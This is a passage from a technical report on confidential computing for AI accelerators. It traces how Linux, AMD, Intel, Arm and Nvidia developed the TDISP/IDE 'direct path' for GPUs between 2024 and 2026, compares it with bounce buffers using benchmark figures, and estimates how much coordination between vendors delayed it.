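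The merged code has 23 commits and adds about 4,300 lines. The maintainers of the PCI code, AMD's security-processor driver and AMD's IOMMU driver each approved the changes to their parts. Linux 6.19 came out on February 8, 2026, about 22 months after the April 2024 proposal and 16 months after AMD launched the EPYC 9005.

On an AMD machine, an administrator encrypts the link to a device as follows:

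1. The driver for the Secure Processor announces a security manager, which appears in the system as tsm0. Each device that can work with it gains a new directory of control files.
2. The administrator writes "tsm0" to the device's file named "connect".
3. The kernel reserves a stream for the link in the device, the root port and the host bridge, the part of the processor to which the root port belongs. A host bridge may support only a limited number of streams, so another file shows how many remain.
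4. The driver tells the Secure Processor which device and root port to connect, which of the device's certificates to use and which stream numbers to assign.
5. The Secure Processor and the device authenticate and agree on keys. The kernel passes their messages through the device's mailbox, and encryption then starts.

The release also contains early parts of the later phases. For example, the common layer has a function that a host can call to have a vendor's driver bind a device to a virtual machine and lock the device. But the guest's side of the layer consists only of placeholders.

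In Linux 6.19, link encryption covers the wire between a device and the processor, but the device still cannot use a confidential virtual machine's private memory. A GPU therefore still needs a bounce buffer to exchange secret data with the virtual machine. Descriptions of the release can give the wrong impression. Kernel Newbies (2026), a website that summarizes each Linux release, lists link encryption among the main features of 6.19 and says it lets devices encrypt their communication with confidential virtual machines.

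### After 6.19

AMD moved on to the second phase on February 25, 2026, 17 days after the release, when Kardashevskiy posted nine patches for SEV-TIO guests, again under *PCI/TSM*. A guest would write to one file to lock a device and to another to accept it, then load the device's driver. After that, the device could use encrypted memory "right away", and the guest would access the device's private registers through encrypted mappings. One of Kardashevskiy's test devices did not use private registers for its main function, so he included a patch to test them separately.

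These patches continued a discussion from February 2025. They could not go directly into mainline because they depended on Williams's staging tree, which held code still under development, and on three patches from elsewhere. The common part of the second phase had to be merged before them or with them.

Arm's version uses the same two files. In April 2026, *coco/TSM* proposed 11 patches for Arm guests in its fourth request for comments. The guest unloads the device's driver, locks and accepts the device, then loads the driver again. The Arm code gets fingerprints of the device's certificates, measurements and report from the monitor, and checks that the copies it received match them. It also checks that the device's registers appear at the locations given in the report. An administrator could therefore use the same commands on AMD and Arm machines, although the underlying checks differ.

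Intel was still on the first phase. On March 27, 2026, Xu posted 31 patches for link encryption with TDX Connect. The first 13 cleaned up existing TDX code and added support for the module's new extensions, and the other 18 added the driver. Intel aimed for Linux 7.1, which its engineers considered ambitious. Even if they had met that target, the patches would not have let a guest use a device directly, because Intel had left the work on KVM and the IOMMU for later.

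Linux 7.1 did not include them. Linux 7.2 added the virtual tdx_host device that Intel's driver needs, but for a different purpose. Hansen (2026) describes the main change in *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1* as the ability to update the TDX module without restarting the machine. This should help TDX Connect later, because an operator could fix a security flaw in the module without shutting down customers' virtual machines.

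The commit history in *kernel/linux.git/drivers/virt, branch v7.2-rc7* (2026) includes the new device and the module updates, but no link encryption for TDX. On July 4, after 7.2 had closed to new features, Tng (2026) was still commenting on the March patches and suggested a correction to their terminology.

AMD's second phase was not in Linux 7.2 either. The functions for locking and accepting a device from inside a guest would have to go through the common layer, whose main file had not changed since November 14, 2025, according to its history in *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025).

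Linux has since advanced by two versions. Version 7.3 has had at least seven maintenance updates (OpenNET, *Changelog in Linux kernel 7.3.7*), and Torvalds (2026) released the second test version of 7.4, *Linux 7.4-rc2*, on November 8. It is unclear whether either version includes Intel's link encryption or AMD's second phase. Intel's interface is also still changing. Intel (2026) revised the main TDX module specification in May and again in November.

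Williams predicted that the complete solution would take "several more cycles" to reach mainline. Link encryption on AMD processors was merged 11 months later, five releases after the version then in development, but as of Linux 7.2 mainline still lacked the complete solution. Until mainline includes the second and third phases, anyone who wants the direct path on Linux needs a kernel with a vendor's patches.

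## Blackwell: hardware support and what customers can use, 2024 to 2026

Nvidia's GPU hardware was ready for the direct path before Linux was. Nvidia built TEE-IO into Blackwell, the generation of GPUs after Hopper, but in December 2026 its published lists of supported systems still included no configuration that let customers use it. Customers can run confidential workloads on a single Blackwell GPU or on eight joined by encrypted NVLink, but in both cases data from the processor still go through a bounce buffer.

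### From the announcement to the first release

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and described it as the first GPU capable of TEE-IO. The chip had this capability, but no processor that could handle the other end of the link went on sale until September. Nvidia's product page, *Secure data and AI models in use*, advertised "nearly identical performance" with and without encryption for large language models.

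Servers with the B200, Blackwell's main data-center GPU, began to reach customers around the start of 2025. Nvidia made Blackwell's first confidential mode generally available in August 2025, 17 months after announcing the chip and roughly seven months after shipping it. The H100 had taken 23 months from its announcement and 14 to 16 months from shipping. Nvidia was probably faster with Blackwell because it could reuse the bounce-buffer software it had written for Hopper.

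The August release came with driver 580.65.06 and needed version 1.2.0 of the firmware for Nvidia's B200 server boards. It supported only one GPU per virtual machine, a limit Nvidia called temporary. On Blackwell, the software could not yet replace its encryption keys while running. Confidential mode also ruled out GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly. Nvidia lists this feature as incompatible, not as something it might add later. A customer who spreads a model over several servers therefore has to send the traffic between them through the virtual machine's memory.

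The same release added the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a GPU on a plug-in card. Its memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, where an attacker could more easily probe the wiring, so the GPU encrypts the data it stores there.

Nvidia's white paper of the same month is less clear about what customers could use. Nertney and Mandakolathur first present the direct path as an alternative to the bounce buffer for systems with a compatible processor and supported firmware and drivers. They say only near the end that customers can use inline encryption, their term for the direct path's method, "in the future". They also list an eight-GPU mode for Blackwell as currently supported, although the release notes allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. The release notes are the better guide because they specify the versions that customers had to install.

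### Eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink

Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode for Hopper, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Blackwell's NVLink has its own encryption hardware, which works at close to the link's full speed, according to an answer on Nvidia's developer forum in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

Customers had the hardware before the software could use it. One customer in the thread assigned eight GPUs to a confidential virtual machine and found that NVLink did not appear. Someone, apparently from Nvidia, replied that the feature would come in a later release. A customer then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption.

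The eight-GPU mode probably became available around the end of 2025. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) first covered Blackwell in its January 7, 2026 edition. The next edition, from April 6, lists the B200 in both single-GPU and multi-GPU modes. That edition changed only the terminology, so the January edition very likely covered both modes too. If so, the eight-GPU mode became available up to 22 months after Blackwell's announcement and about five months after the single-GPU mode.

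On March 3, 2026, the cloud company Corvex claimed one of the first production deployments, using Intel processors, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*. Corvex also claimed near-native performance.

Encryption changes who can control the switches between the GPUs. With Hopper, the customer's virtual machine controls the switches and runs Fabric Manager, the program that configures them. With Blackwell, the virtual machine receives only the GPUs. In Nertney's instructions, the administrator installs Fabric Manager on the host, but it can also run in the customer's virtual machine or in a separate maintenance virtual machine. The operator can safely keep control of the switches because they should carry only encrypted data.

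The customer also has to keep Nvidia's driver loaded. When the driver exits, it destroys the session keys, and the GPU will not start another SPDM session until a reset has erased its contents. Nertney therefore tells customers to turn on a setting that keeps the driver running when no program is using the GPU.

### What each mode needs

| | One GPU | Up to eight GPUs | Direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
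| Host processor | Any supported one with SEV-SNP or TDX | Any supported one with SEV-SNP or TDX | One with TDISP and IDE, such as EPYC 9005 or many Xeon 6 models |
| GPU software | Driver 580.65.06 and B200 firmware 1.2.0 in the first release | Driver 590 in the first confirmed report | Nvidia has promised support but named no versions in its white paper |
| Switches | None needed | NVLink switches, with Fabric Manager | Any PCIe switch must let IDE traffic through |
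| Path from the processor | Bounce buffer | Bounce buffer | GPU reads private memory |
| First available on the B200 | August 2025 | By January 2026 | No release found in Nvidia's support documents |

The direct path is an alternative way to connect the processor to the GPUs, so it could work with one GPU or eight. NVLink encryption is separate. A customer can already encrypt traffic between eight GPUs without IDE or TDISP, because Nvidia makes everything at both ends of those links.

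Nvidia's software now also depends less on special versions of Linux. In August 2025, Intel hosts needed a vendor's modified kernel. Nertney's April 2026 guide uses Ubuntu 25.10, an ordinary release, on both Intel and AMD hosts. But Nertney warns that Nvidia supports only very specific combinations of hardware and software, because vendors have tested different combinations.

### The position in December 2026

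The instructions in Nertney's guide appear to cover only the bounce buffer. The firmware settings it lists for the host turn on memory encryption and SEV-SNP or TDX, but none turn on IDE or TDISP. The guide also accepts processors that predate TEE-IO, such as AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Emerald Rapids. It gives them the same basic procedure as Turin (EPYC 9005) and Granite Rapids (Xeon 6 with performance cores), which have TEE-IO hardware. A procedure that works on all of these processors has to use the bounce buffer, because the older ones lack that hardware.

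More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, as it stood on November 30, 2026, covers the company's reference design for confidential containers, which are packaged applications that run inside confidential virtual machines. It lists the B200 in single-GPU and multi-GPU modes but does not mention the direct path. The only AMD processors it lists are Genoa and Milan, which lack SEV-TIO. For both AMD and Intel hosts, Nvidia recommends Ubuntu 25.10 with its default kernel, version 6.17. Mainline Linux did not gain even link encryption until version 6.19, and then only for AMD.

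Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a Dell server with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and two EPYC 9555 processors. The template labels the processors as Genoa, but their model number belongs to the newer EPYC 9005 series, which supports SEV-TIO. The configuration still uses SEV-SNP and the single-GPU mode that Nvidia introduced with a bounce buffer.

Nvidia does not appear to publicly support the direct path on either Intel or AMD processors, even in preview. Nvidia and a cloud provider could still be running a private trial, and a company with its own hypervisor would not have to wait for Linux to support the host side.

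### What the cloud providers offer

The main clouds sell confidential GPUs that use bounce buffers. In a joint post that IN2P3 republished, Mike Ferron-Jones of Intel and Dan Middleton of Nvidia say that Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Oracle use this method in production. They do not say which of these companies use Blackwell and which use Hopper. The post is undated, but its recommended software includes Ubuntu 25.10, so they probably wrote it in October 2025 or later.

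Other suppliers have been slower. Red Hat still classified confidential GPU features in OpenShift, its container software, as a technology preview, according to Nvidia's list of supported platforms. Lenovo's guide, Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* (2026), covers Hopper GPUs, although Lenovo updated it in late March 2026.

Microsoft has made the clearest public commitment to the direct path. When Intel announced hardware support for TDX Connect in 2025, Vikas Bhatia, head of product for Azure confidential computing, said Microsoft was "excited to productize" the feature in future generations of Azure's confidential virtual machines. In the statement, which AnandP quotes, Bhatia gave no date and did not mention a GPU.

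Azure probably could not have offered TDX Connect in production that year, because Intel's first production release was still pending in December. It is unclear whether Microsoft has offered it since. Microsoft develops its own hypervisor, so it can add host support without waiting for Linux. Customers running Linux in their virtual machines would still need a guest kernel that can check and accept a device, and mainline Linux did not have this capability as of version 7.2.

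### Google's TPU and other devices

The first major cloud product with a direct path may use Google's own AI chip, the TPU, instead of an Nvidia GPU. Google announced the TPU 8tx on November 9, 2026 (Vahdat, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, 2026). The 8tx combines an existing TPU with AMD's EPYC 9005 processors, and AMD calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, 2026).

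The system AMD describes sounds a lot like TEE-IO. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, it checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration, then grants it direct access to protected memory. Data stay encrypted on the way to the accelerator. The EPYC 9005 supports SEV-TIO, which works this way. But TechRadar does not mention TDISP, and reports that key security details are still unpublished. Google makes the accelerator and runs the cloud, so it could have designed its own protocol.

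Customers probably cannot rent the system yet. In November, Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines, according to TechRadar. TechRadar also cites the hardware site ServeTheHome, which linked Google's choice of processor to a qualification schedule in 2027. Google also plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centers. Attestation would be especially useful to model owners there, because Google would not control the building.

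Google chose the EPYC 9005 partly because the TPU connects over PCIe 5, so a newer processor with PCIe 6 would not have made the link faster. If the 8tx uses TDISP, it will have a direct path over PCIe 5.

There is no clear record of an AMD or Intel accelerator, or of any network card, shipping with a working direct path before Blackwell. In a 2025 announcement, AnandP named Blackwell as a platform that would support TEE-IO and said Intel was still working with other device makers on the PCIe protocols. Even if another maker had finished a device by then, customers with Intel processors would have had to wait for the production release of TDX Connect. On AMD machines, developers could test devices with patched kernels, but this was not a supported product.

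### How fast the direct path could be

There seem to be no published measurements of the direct path on a Blackwell GPU. In slides for the USENIX Security conference, Sridhara (2024) compared about 4 GB a second for the H100's bounce buffer with up to 256 GB a second for PCIe 6. This comparison overstates the possible gain because the higher figure is a theoretical maximum that counts both directions together, and because the EPYC 9005 and Xeon 6 use PCIe 5, which is half as fast.

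A rough estimate can start from the 51.6 GB a second that Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200 without confidential mode. Suppose that each packet carries 256 bytes of data and about 24 bytes of headers and error checks, for a total of 280. IDE adds about 16 bytes, 12 for the authentication code and 4 for the prefix, so the total rises to 296. The same link would then carry data at:

51.6 GB/s × 280 ÷ 296 ≈ 49 GB/s

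This is about five times the 10 GB a second that the bounce buffer reached for large transfers in the same study. The estimate assumes that the encryption hardware keeps up with the link and that the IOMMU's extra checks add no overhead, so a real system might be slower.

Faster transfers would help most when a server loads or switches models. At other times, the delay in sending commands often matters more, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The direct path should reduce that delay too, because the driver could leave its commands in private memory and the PCIe ports would encrypt them in hardware when the GPU fetched them. The time saved in practice depends on Nvidia's software.

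### Nvidia's results without the direct path

Nvidia's own tests suggest that large models can run well without the direct path. In 2026 it ran Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on the B300, an improved version of the B200. It varied the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the input, and the model produced 1,024 tokens in response to each request. The table gives the throughput lost by turning confidential mode on:

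| Simultaneous requests | Inputs of 1,024 tokens | Inputs of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance with confidential computing turned on, but only two of the 14 tests did that well. The average loss was 3.9%. The loss was usually smaller with longer inputs, as expected. Larger batches should also reduce the loss, but with short inputs it rose from 2.0% at 4 requests per batch to 7.5% at 128, which Nvidia does not explain.

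Nvidia does not name the transfer path, but its test machine used Intel TDX and Linux 6.17, and it warns that confidential mode reduces the bandwidth between the processor and the GPU, which suggests a bounce buffer. Nvidia's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026) dates the driver to April 28, 2026, so Nvidia was still testing on this kind of system more than two years after announcing Blackwell.

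The software included changes that many customers would not have had. SGLang, which ran the model, read back new tokens in a separate thread, as in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Nvidia also changed FlashInfer, a library that times several versions of a GPU program and picks the fastest. Confidential mode does not support the timers FlashInfer normally uses, so Nvidia had it read a clock on the GPU instead.

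Nvidia also measured the time from a request to the first token but left it out of the published table. This omission matters because, in Wang and colleagues' tests on Google's H100s, confidential mode affected that delay more than it affected throughput.

### A finished product or a temporary one

Ferron-Jones and Middleton describe bounce buffers as "production ready" and encourage customers to use them now. Elsewhere, Intel calls the method a "stepping stone". In *Confidential Computing: Powering the Next Generation of Trusted AI*, Intel's O'Neill, Hopkins and Schrater explain that bounce buffers provide the core functions, with some loss of performance, until TDX Connect is available.

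These descriptions are compatible, although each suits a different sales pitch. Bounce buffers are finished in the sense that vendors support them and cloud providers sell them. A customer who keeps one large model loaded may have little reason to wait for the direct path, but a company that often switches between models or runs small ones could gain much more from it.

Intel and Nvidia intend to move to TEE-IO, and Ferron-Jones and Middleton say that Xeon 6 processors and Nvidia's confidential-computing technology are already "architecturally prepared" for TDX Connect. Companies with B200s may therefore get the direct path through new firmware and software, provided that their processors and any PCIe switches support it. Ferron-Jones and Middleton give no date, saying only that adoption will come as the surrounding software matures.

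## How much time coordination between vendors added

Coordination between vendors has probably delayed the direct path by 6 to 15 months so far. The estimate is rough because the direct path has not yet reached customers, and because features that needed only one chipmaker also waited years for software.

### Dates and intervals

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX show how long a confidential-computing feature takes when only one chipmaker is involved. Each protects virtual machines with the processor alone, so AMD and Intel did not need a GPU maker's help or a standards body's approval. They still had to get their code into Linux, and cloud companies had to build services on the features.

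AMD published the design of SEV-SNP in January 2020 and launched the first processors with it, the EPYC 7003 series, in March 2021. Intel published the design of TDX in about September 2020. TDX first appeared in the 4th-generation Xeon processors of January 2023, although Intel initially offered it only through a few cloud companies.

| Milestone | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Bounce buffer on H100 | Bounce buffer on B200 | Direct path on B200 |
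|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification published | January 2020 | About September 2020 | None (Nvidia's own design) | None (Nvidia's own design) | July 2022 (TDISP) |
| Chip shipping | March 2021 | January 2023 | Late 2022 | About January 2025 | Processors, September and October 2024; GPU, about January 2025 |
| Vendor software generally available | No clear date | No clear date | March 2024 | August 2025 | Not by November 30, 2026 |
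| Mainline Linux host support | September 2024 (6.11) | July 2025 (6.16) | Same as its host processor | Same as its host processor | Link encryption on AMD, February 2026 (6.19); the rest not in 7.2 |
| Cloud service generally available | July 2022 (Azure) | By September 2025 (Google) | September 2024 (Azure) | By March 2026 (Corvex) | None known |

If a milestone is still missing, the intervals below end on November 30, 2026, the date of Nvidia's latest available list of supported platforms. Intervals for the direct path start from AMD's EPYC 9005, the processor with the most complete Linux support. All figures are in calendar months.

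| Interval | SEV-SNP | TDX | Direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification to processor | 14 | 28 | 27 |
| Processor to mainline Linux host support | 42 | 30 | 16 for link encryption; at least 21 for the rest |
| Processor to cloud service | 16 | At most 32 | At least 25 |
| Specification to cloud service | 30 | At most 60 | At least 52 |

The TDX figures for cloud services are upper limits. Google was selling confidential H100s on TDX machines by September 2025, but its TDX service without GPUs is probably older.

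The direct path took about as long as TDX to get from a published design to a processor. Its first phase reached mainline Linux faster than SEV-SNP or TDX did, but that phase covers only link encryption. The direct path is clearly behind SEV-SNP in reaching a cloud. Whether it is also behind TDX depends on when Google's first TDX service became generally available.

### The same GPU with and without the direct path

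The B200 allows the clearest comparison because its hardware supports both the bounce-buffer mode and the direct path. Nvidia made the bounce-buffer mode generally available in August 2025. If the direct path was still unavailable on November 30, 2026, the gap is at least 15 months.

The evidence for the first ten of those months is more direct. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that TDISP depended on hardware and driver support "not yet shipping" on their system, a server with B200 GPUs and Xeon 6 processors. For the other five months, the evidence is that Nvidia's published lists do not include the direct path, though they might omit a private trial.

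Nvidia was also still improving the older method. In August 2025, confidential mode did not support a standard CUDA function for timing work on the GPU. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's notes for driver 595.91.07 described a fix to that function "specifically for bounce-buffer CC modes". The wording might mean the driver now has another kind of confidential mode, but the notes do not identify one.

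Comparing two methods on the same GPU excludes the time spent waiting for new chips. By early 2025, customers could buy the B200, as well as Intel and AMD processors with the necessary hardware.

But a gap of 15 months overstates the effect of coordination, because Nvidia had already written most of the bounce buffer software for the H100. The direct path needs new firmware and drivers, which would take time to write even if Nvidia made the processor too.

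One way to correct for this is to look at how long Nvidia took to finish other confidential modes after the GPU itself had shipped. None of these modes used IDE or TDISP. Adding each interval to January 2025 gives a date by which Nvidia might have finished the direct path on the B200 without waiting for anyone else:

| Earlier mode | Months from GPU shipping to software | Same interval from January 2025 | Direct path's delay by November 30, 2026 |
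|---|---|---|---|
| B200, one GPU | 7 | August 2025 | 15 months |
| B200, eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink | About 12 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| H100, one GPU | 14 to 16 | March to May 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| H100, eight GPUs (Protected PCIe) | 28 to 30 | May to July 2027 | None yet |

The H100's single-GPU mode is probably the fairest comparison, because it required Nvidia to build a new kind of secure connection. That comparison gives a delay of 6 to 8 months. Protected PCIe took much longer even though it didn't involve a second chipmaker, so it would be a mistake to read too much into any of these figures.

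### SEV-SNP and TDX also waited for Linux

Only one chipmaker, AMD, developed SEV-SNP, but mainline Linux could not host SEV-SNP virtual machines until three and a half years after the processors went on sale. Meanwhile, AMD kept its own patched kernel on GitHub, and some Linux distributions carried parts of the same code, according to Phoronix's *AMD With Upstream Linux Nears "The Ultimate Goal Of Confidential Computing"*.

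The last steps, merging host support into Linux, were slow too. In early 2024 the maintainers merged the processor part into Linux 6.9, but the KVM part missed the deadline. Phoronix expected it in 6.10, but it arrived in 6.11. Even then, the host could not supply the certificates that go with a virtual machine's attestation report, because developers were still discussing the interface for fetching them, according to Phoronix's *Initial AMD SEV-SNP KVM Guest VM Support Merged Into Linux 6.11*.

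These delays also affected confidential GPUs. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, AMD hosts needed at least Linux 6.11, the first version that could host SEV-SNP. Intel hosts needed a modified version of Linux 6.12 because no finished mainline release could host TDX virtual machines when Nvidia was preparing its software.

Some of the direct path's delay in Linux came from earlier features that each needed only one chipmaker, because mainline needed SEV-SNP before SEV-TIO and TDX before TDX Connect. Linux 6.11 came out in September 2024, only a month before AMD launched the EPYC 9005. Linux 6.16, the first version that could host TDX, came out ten months after the first Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

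SEV-SNP and TDX did involve some coordination. Both depend on KVM's shared code for private guest memory, and the interface that delayed SEV-SNP's certificates was for the whole community to decide. Their timelines show how long a feature takes with only one chipmaker involved, but that company could not decide everything itself.

A cloud company with its own hypervisor can avoid much of the wait for Linux support. Microsoft offered SEV-SNP virtual machines on Azure 26 months before mainline Linux could host them. Negotiations among Linux developers therefore cannot fully explain why Azure has not publicly announced a service with a direct path.

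Microsoft was much slower with TDX. It made Azure's TDX virtual machines on 5th-generation Xeon processors generally available on February 26, 2026, in two regions of the western United States, according to *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (2026), a post by the Microsoft employee simranparkhe. Intel had launched those processors 26 months earlier, in December 2023. By that measure, the direct path was not yet late at the end of November 2026, when 26 months had also passed since Intel began selling the Xeon 6 processors that support TDX Connect.

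The Azure service may have needed extra time because it was Azure's first confidential offering to use OpenHCL, an open-source layer that runs inside the virtual machine and handles services for the guest operating system. Still, it is an example of how a cloud company and one chipmaker can take more than two years to turn a processor feature into a product.

### Vera Rubin, where Nvidia supplies every chip

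Vera Rubin NVL72 comes closest to testing the direct path without a second chipmaker. The rack combines 72 Rubin GPUs, which succeed Blackwell, with 36 Vera CPUs. Nvidia makes both chips and the links that join them.

Nvidia presented the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at the CES trade show in January 2026 and promised it for the second half of the year. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), Nvidia senior director Dion Harris called it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", covering the processors, the GPUs and the NVLink connections. Harris attributed this to a confidential-computing feature in the Vera processor.

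The hardware arrived on schedule. It became generally available on Oracle's cloud on October 27, 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale*, 2026). Oracle released servers with only Vera processors at the same time (Roach, *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, 2026).

It is much less clear whether customers can use the confidential mode. In late November, Nvidia's product page marked the rack as "Available Now" but listed no confidential-computing feature. Nvidia's list of platforms for confidential containers includes only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs paired with AMD or Intel processors. In June, GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* named 11 cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, but did not specify which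 would use it on Vera Rubin.

On October 21, 2026, Nvidia announced Confidential Bare Metal, a mode for customers who rent a whole server and run their own software on it without the cloud company's hypervisor. According to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina, Nvidia also extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, the previous rack with Nvidia's own processors, and to servers that combine eight Rubin GPUs with x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make.

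The report does not mention Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia may have considered it already covered, or its software may not have been ready. If the software was not ready, Rubin GPUs got confidential computing with another company's processors before getting it with Nvidia's own. That would not necessarily mean the direct path was available, because the x86 servers could use a bounce buffer instead.

#### What the confidential mode depends on

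On Vera Rubin, the CPU and GPU communicate over NVLink-C2C, Nvidia's own link between chips, instead of PCIe. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that every bus in the rack is encrypted. IDE encrypts PCIe traffic, so it would not cover NVLink-C2C. Nvidia could have designed its own protection for that link without asking PCI-SIG. It is unclear whether Nvidia reused parts of TDISP, such as its procedure for locking a device.

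Nvidia has a strong reason to avoid a bounce buffer here. NVLink-C2C can carry 1.8 TB a second, or about 900 GB a second in each direction. The 10 GB a second that Asad and Grunseid measured for large transfers on a B200 would use only about 1% of the bandwidth in one direction.

Even this rack may depend on other organizations. Vera uses Arm's instruction set, and StorageReview says it is fully compatible with version 9.2 of the Arm architecture. If Nvidia uses Arm's CCA to protect virtual machines, it also needs Arm's specifications, a Realm Management Monitor and changes to Linux. That work is at an early stage. In July 2025, Aneesh Kumar K.V requested comments on the first version of *ARM CCA Device Assignment support* (2025), a 38-patch series for connecting devices to CCA virtual machines. The developers were still requesting comments on the guest's part in April 2026.

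It is too early to tell from Vera Rubin how much time coordination between vendors added, because customers have had the hardware for only about a month. The confidential software will be ready around May 2027 if Nvidia finishes it as quickly as it did for the B200, or between December 2027 and February 2028 if it takes as long as it did for the H100.

The Rubin generation should eventually provide a better comparison than Blackwell. Nvidia sells the same GPU with its own Vera processors and with x86 ones, and Roach reports that Oracle plans to attach Rubin GPUs to Xeon 6 hosts. If the Vera version gets a direct path long before the x86 version, coordination between vendors will be the most likely reason. If both versions get one at the same time, or neither does, something else probably caused the delay.

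### Writing the standards, waiting for chips and finishing the software

Almost seven years passed between the first version of SPDM and the end of November 2026. That time divides into three stages of similar length:

| Stage | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standards | SPDM 1.0, December 2019 | TDISP, July 2022 | 31 |
| Waiting for chips | TDISP, July 2022 | B200 shipping, about January 2025 | 30 |
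| Finishing the software | B200 shipping, about January 2025 | Unfinished on November 30, 2026 | At least 22 |

The work overlapped more than the table shows. Chip design must have begun well before TDISP was final, because Nvidia announced Blackwell only 20 months later and a data-center chip usually takes several years to develop. Linux developers were discussing a common design by April 2024, nine months before the B200 shipped. AMD posted a prototype in August 2024, before its processor was on sale.

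Work on the specifications also continued after the chips shipped. PCI-SIG was correcting IDE in December 2025, and Intel was still revising the calls between virtual machines and hypervisors in 2026, so software developers were working with interfaces that could still change.

Most of the first stage was coordination, since companies had to agree on a text. But a company working alone would also have had to design a protocol, and companies rarely reveal how long that takes. Nvidia's design for the H100 was ready before PCI-SIG finished TDISP, but it was simpler.

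Coordination between vendors added time to the second stage only if it made TDISP miss an earlier generation of chips. TDISP did miss the H100, which Nvidia announced four months before the standard was finished. The next generation came two years later, so missing a deadline by a few months can delay a feature by two years.

TDISP could hardly have been ready in time for the H100. The chip's designers would have needed a stable text long before March 2022, perhaps by early 2021, when PCI-SIG had only just started on TDISP. A faster committee might have saved several months, but it would have had to start a year or more earlier to get the standard into the H100. AMD and Intel would have needed a stable text just as early for their processors of late 2022 and early 2023.

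Only the third stage has a delay that the chip schedule cannot explain. The hardware has been available since January 2025, and the remaining work has been on firmware, drivers, operating systems and testing.

### Evidence that coordination caused the delay

Nvidia agreed in July 2023 to support TDX Connect (SiliconANGLE, 2023), but 40 months later there was still no public release. When Intel announced hardware support in 2025, SecurityWeek reported that the plan required partnerships with GPU makers and that neither Nvidia nor Microsoft had given a date.

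This arrangement gives each company a reason to wait. Nvidia cannot sell the direct path until Intel or AMD has production firmware and a host operating system supports it. Intel has little to offer GPU customers until Nvidia releases its part. A cloud company has to test the whole combination, so it can start only when the last part arrives. Intel's production release of TDX Connect was still pending in December 2025.

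The Linux work provides the most detailed record. In March 2025 Williams described "many small details to negotiate" between companies, and expected more of them when the work reached VFIO, IOMMUFD and KVM. The second version of the common code in *PCI/TSM* came with a full page of changes that reviewers at AMD, Arm, Huawei, Intel and Google had requested. Williams also warned that each device could behave differently when changing between TDISP states.

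The common layer went through eight versions in the 11 months between Williams's first version and the merge into his own tree. Agreeing on the first phase therefore added at most 11 months in Linux, because a single company's code would also have gone through review. SEV-SNP had a long review with many revisions even though there were no rival implementations to reconcile.

The Linux record shows that the companies spent a lot of effort on coordination, but not that coordination made the code slower to merge. Without that work, their engineers might have started sooner on the later phases, which a guest needs before it can use a GPU directly.

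### Weak demand while bounce buffers were good enough

Customers had less reason to press for the direct path because bounce buffers worked well for many of them. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a language model with 229 billion parameters, on B200 GPUs with well-configured software. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Most of that loss came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs, which the direct path would not change.

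Some large customers did not wait for the direct path. Google Cloud is hosting part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for running AI requests from its customers' devices, and says the system combines TDX with confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia had not released the direct path, so the system almost certainly uses bounce buffers. If Apple, which heavily advertises its privacy protections, accepts that method, other customers probably will too.

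Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found larger slowdowns but also ways to reduce them. On the B300, confidential mode reduced throughput by 13% to 27% when the software had not been adapted to it. Changing one setting in vLLM recovered 57% of the loss in one type of test. They also wrote a program that loads models by sending the weights through several secure channels at once. It cut the loading time of GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4.

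Better software solved much of the loading problem on existing hardware, which weakens one of the best arguments for the direct path.

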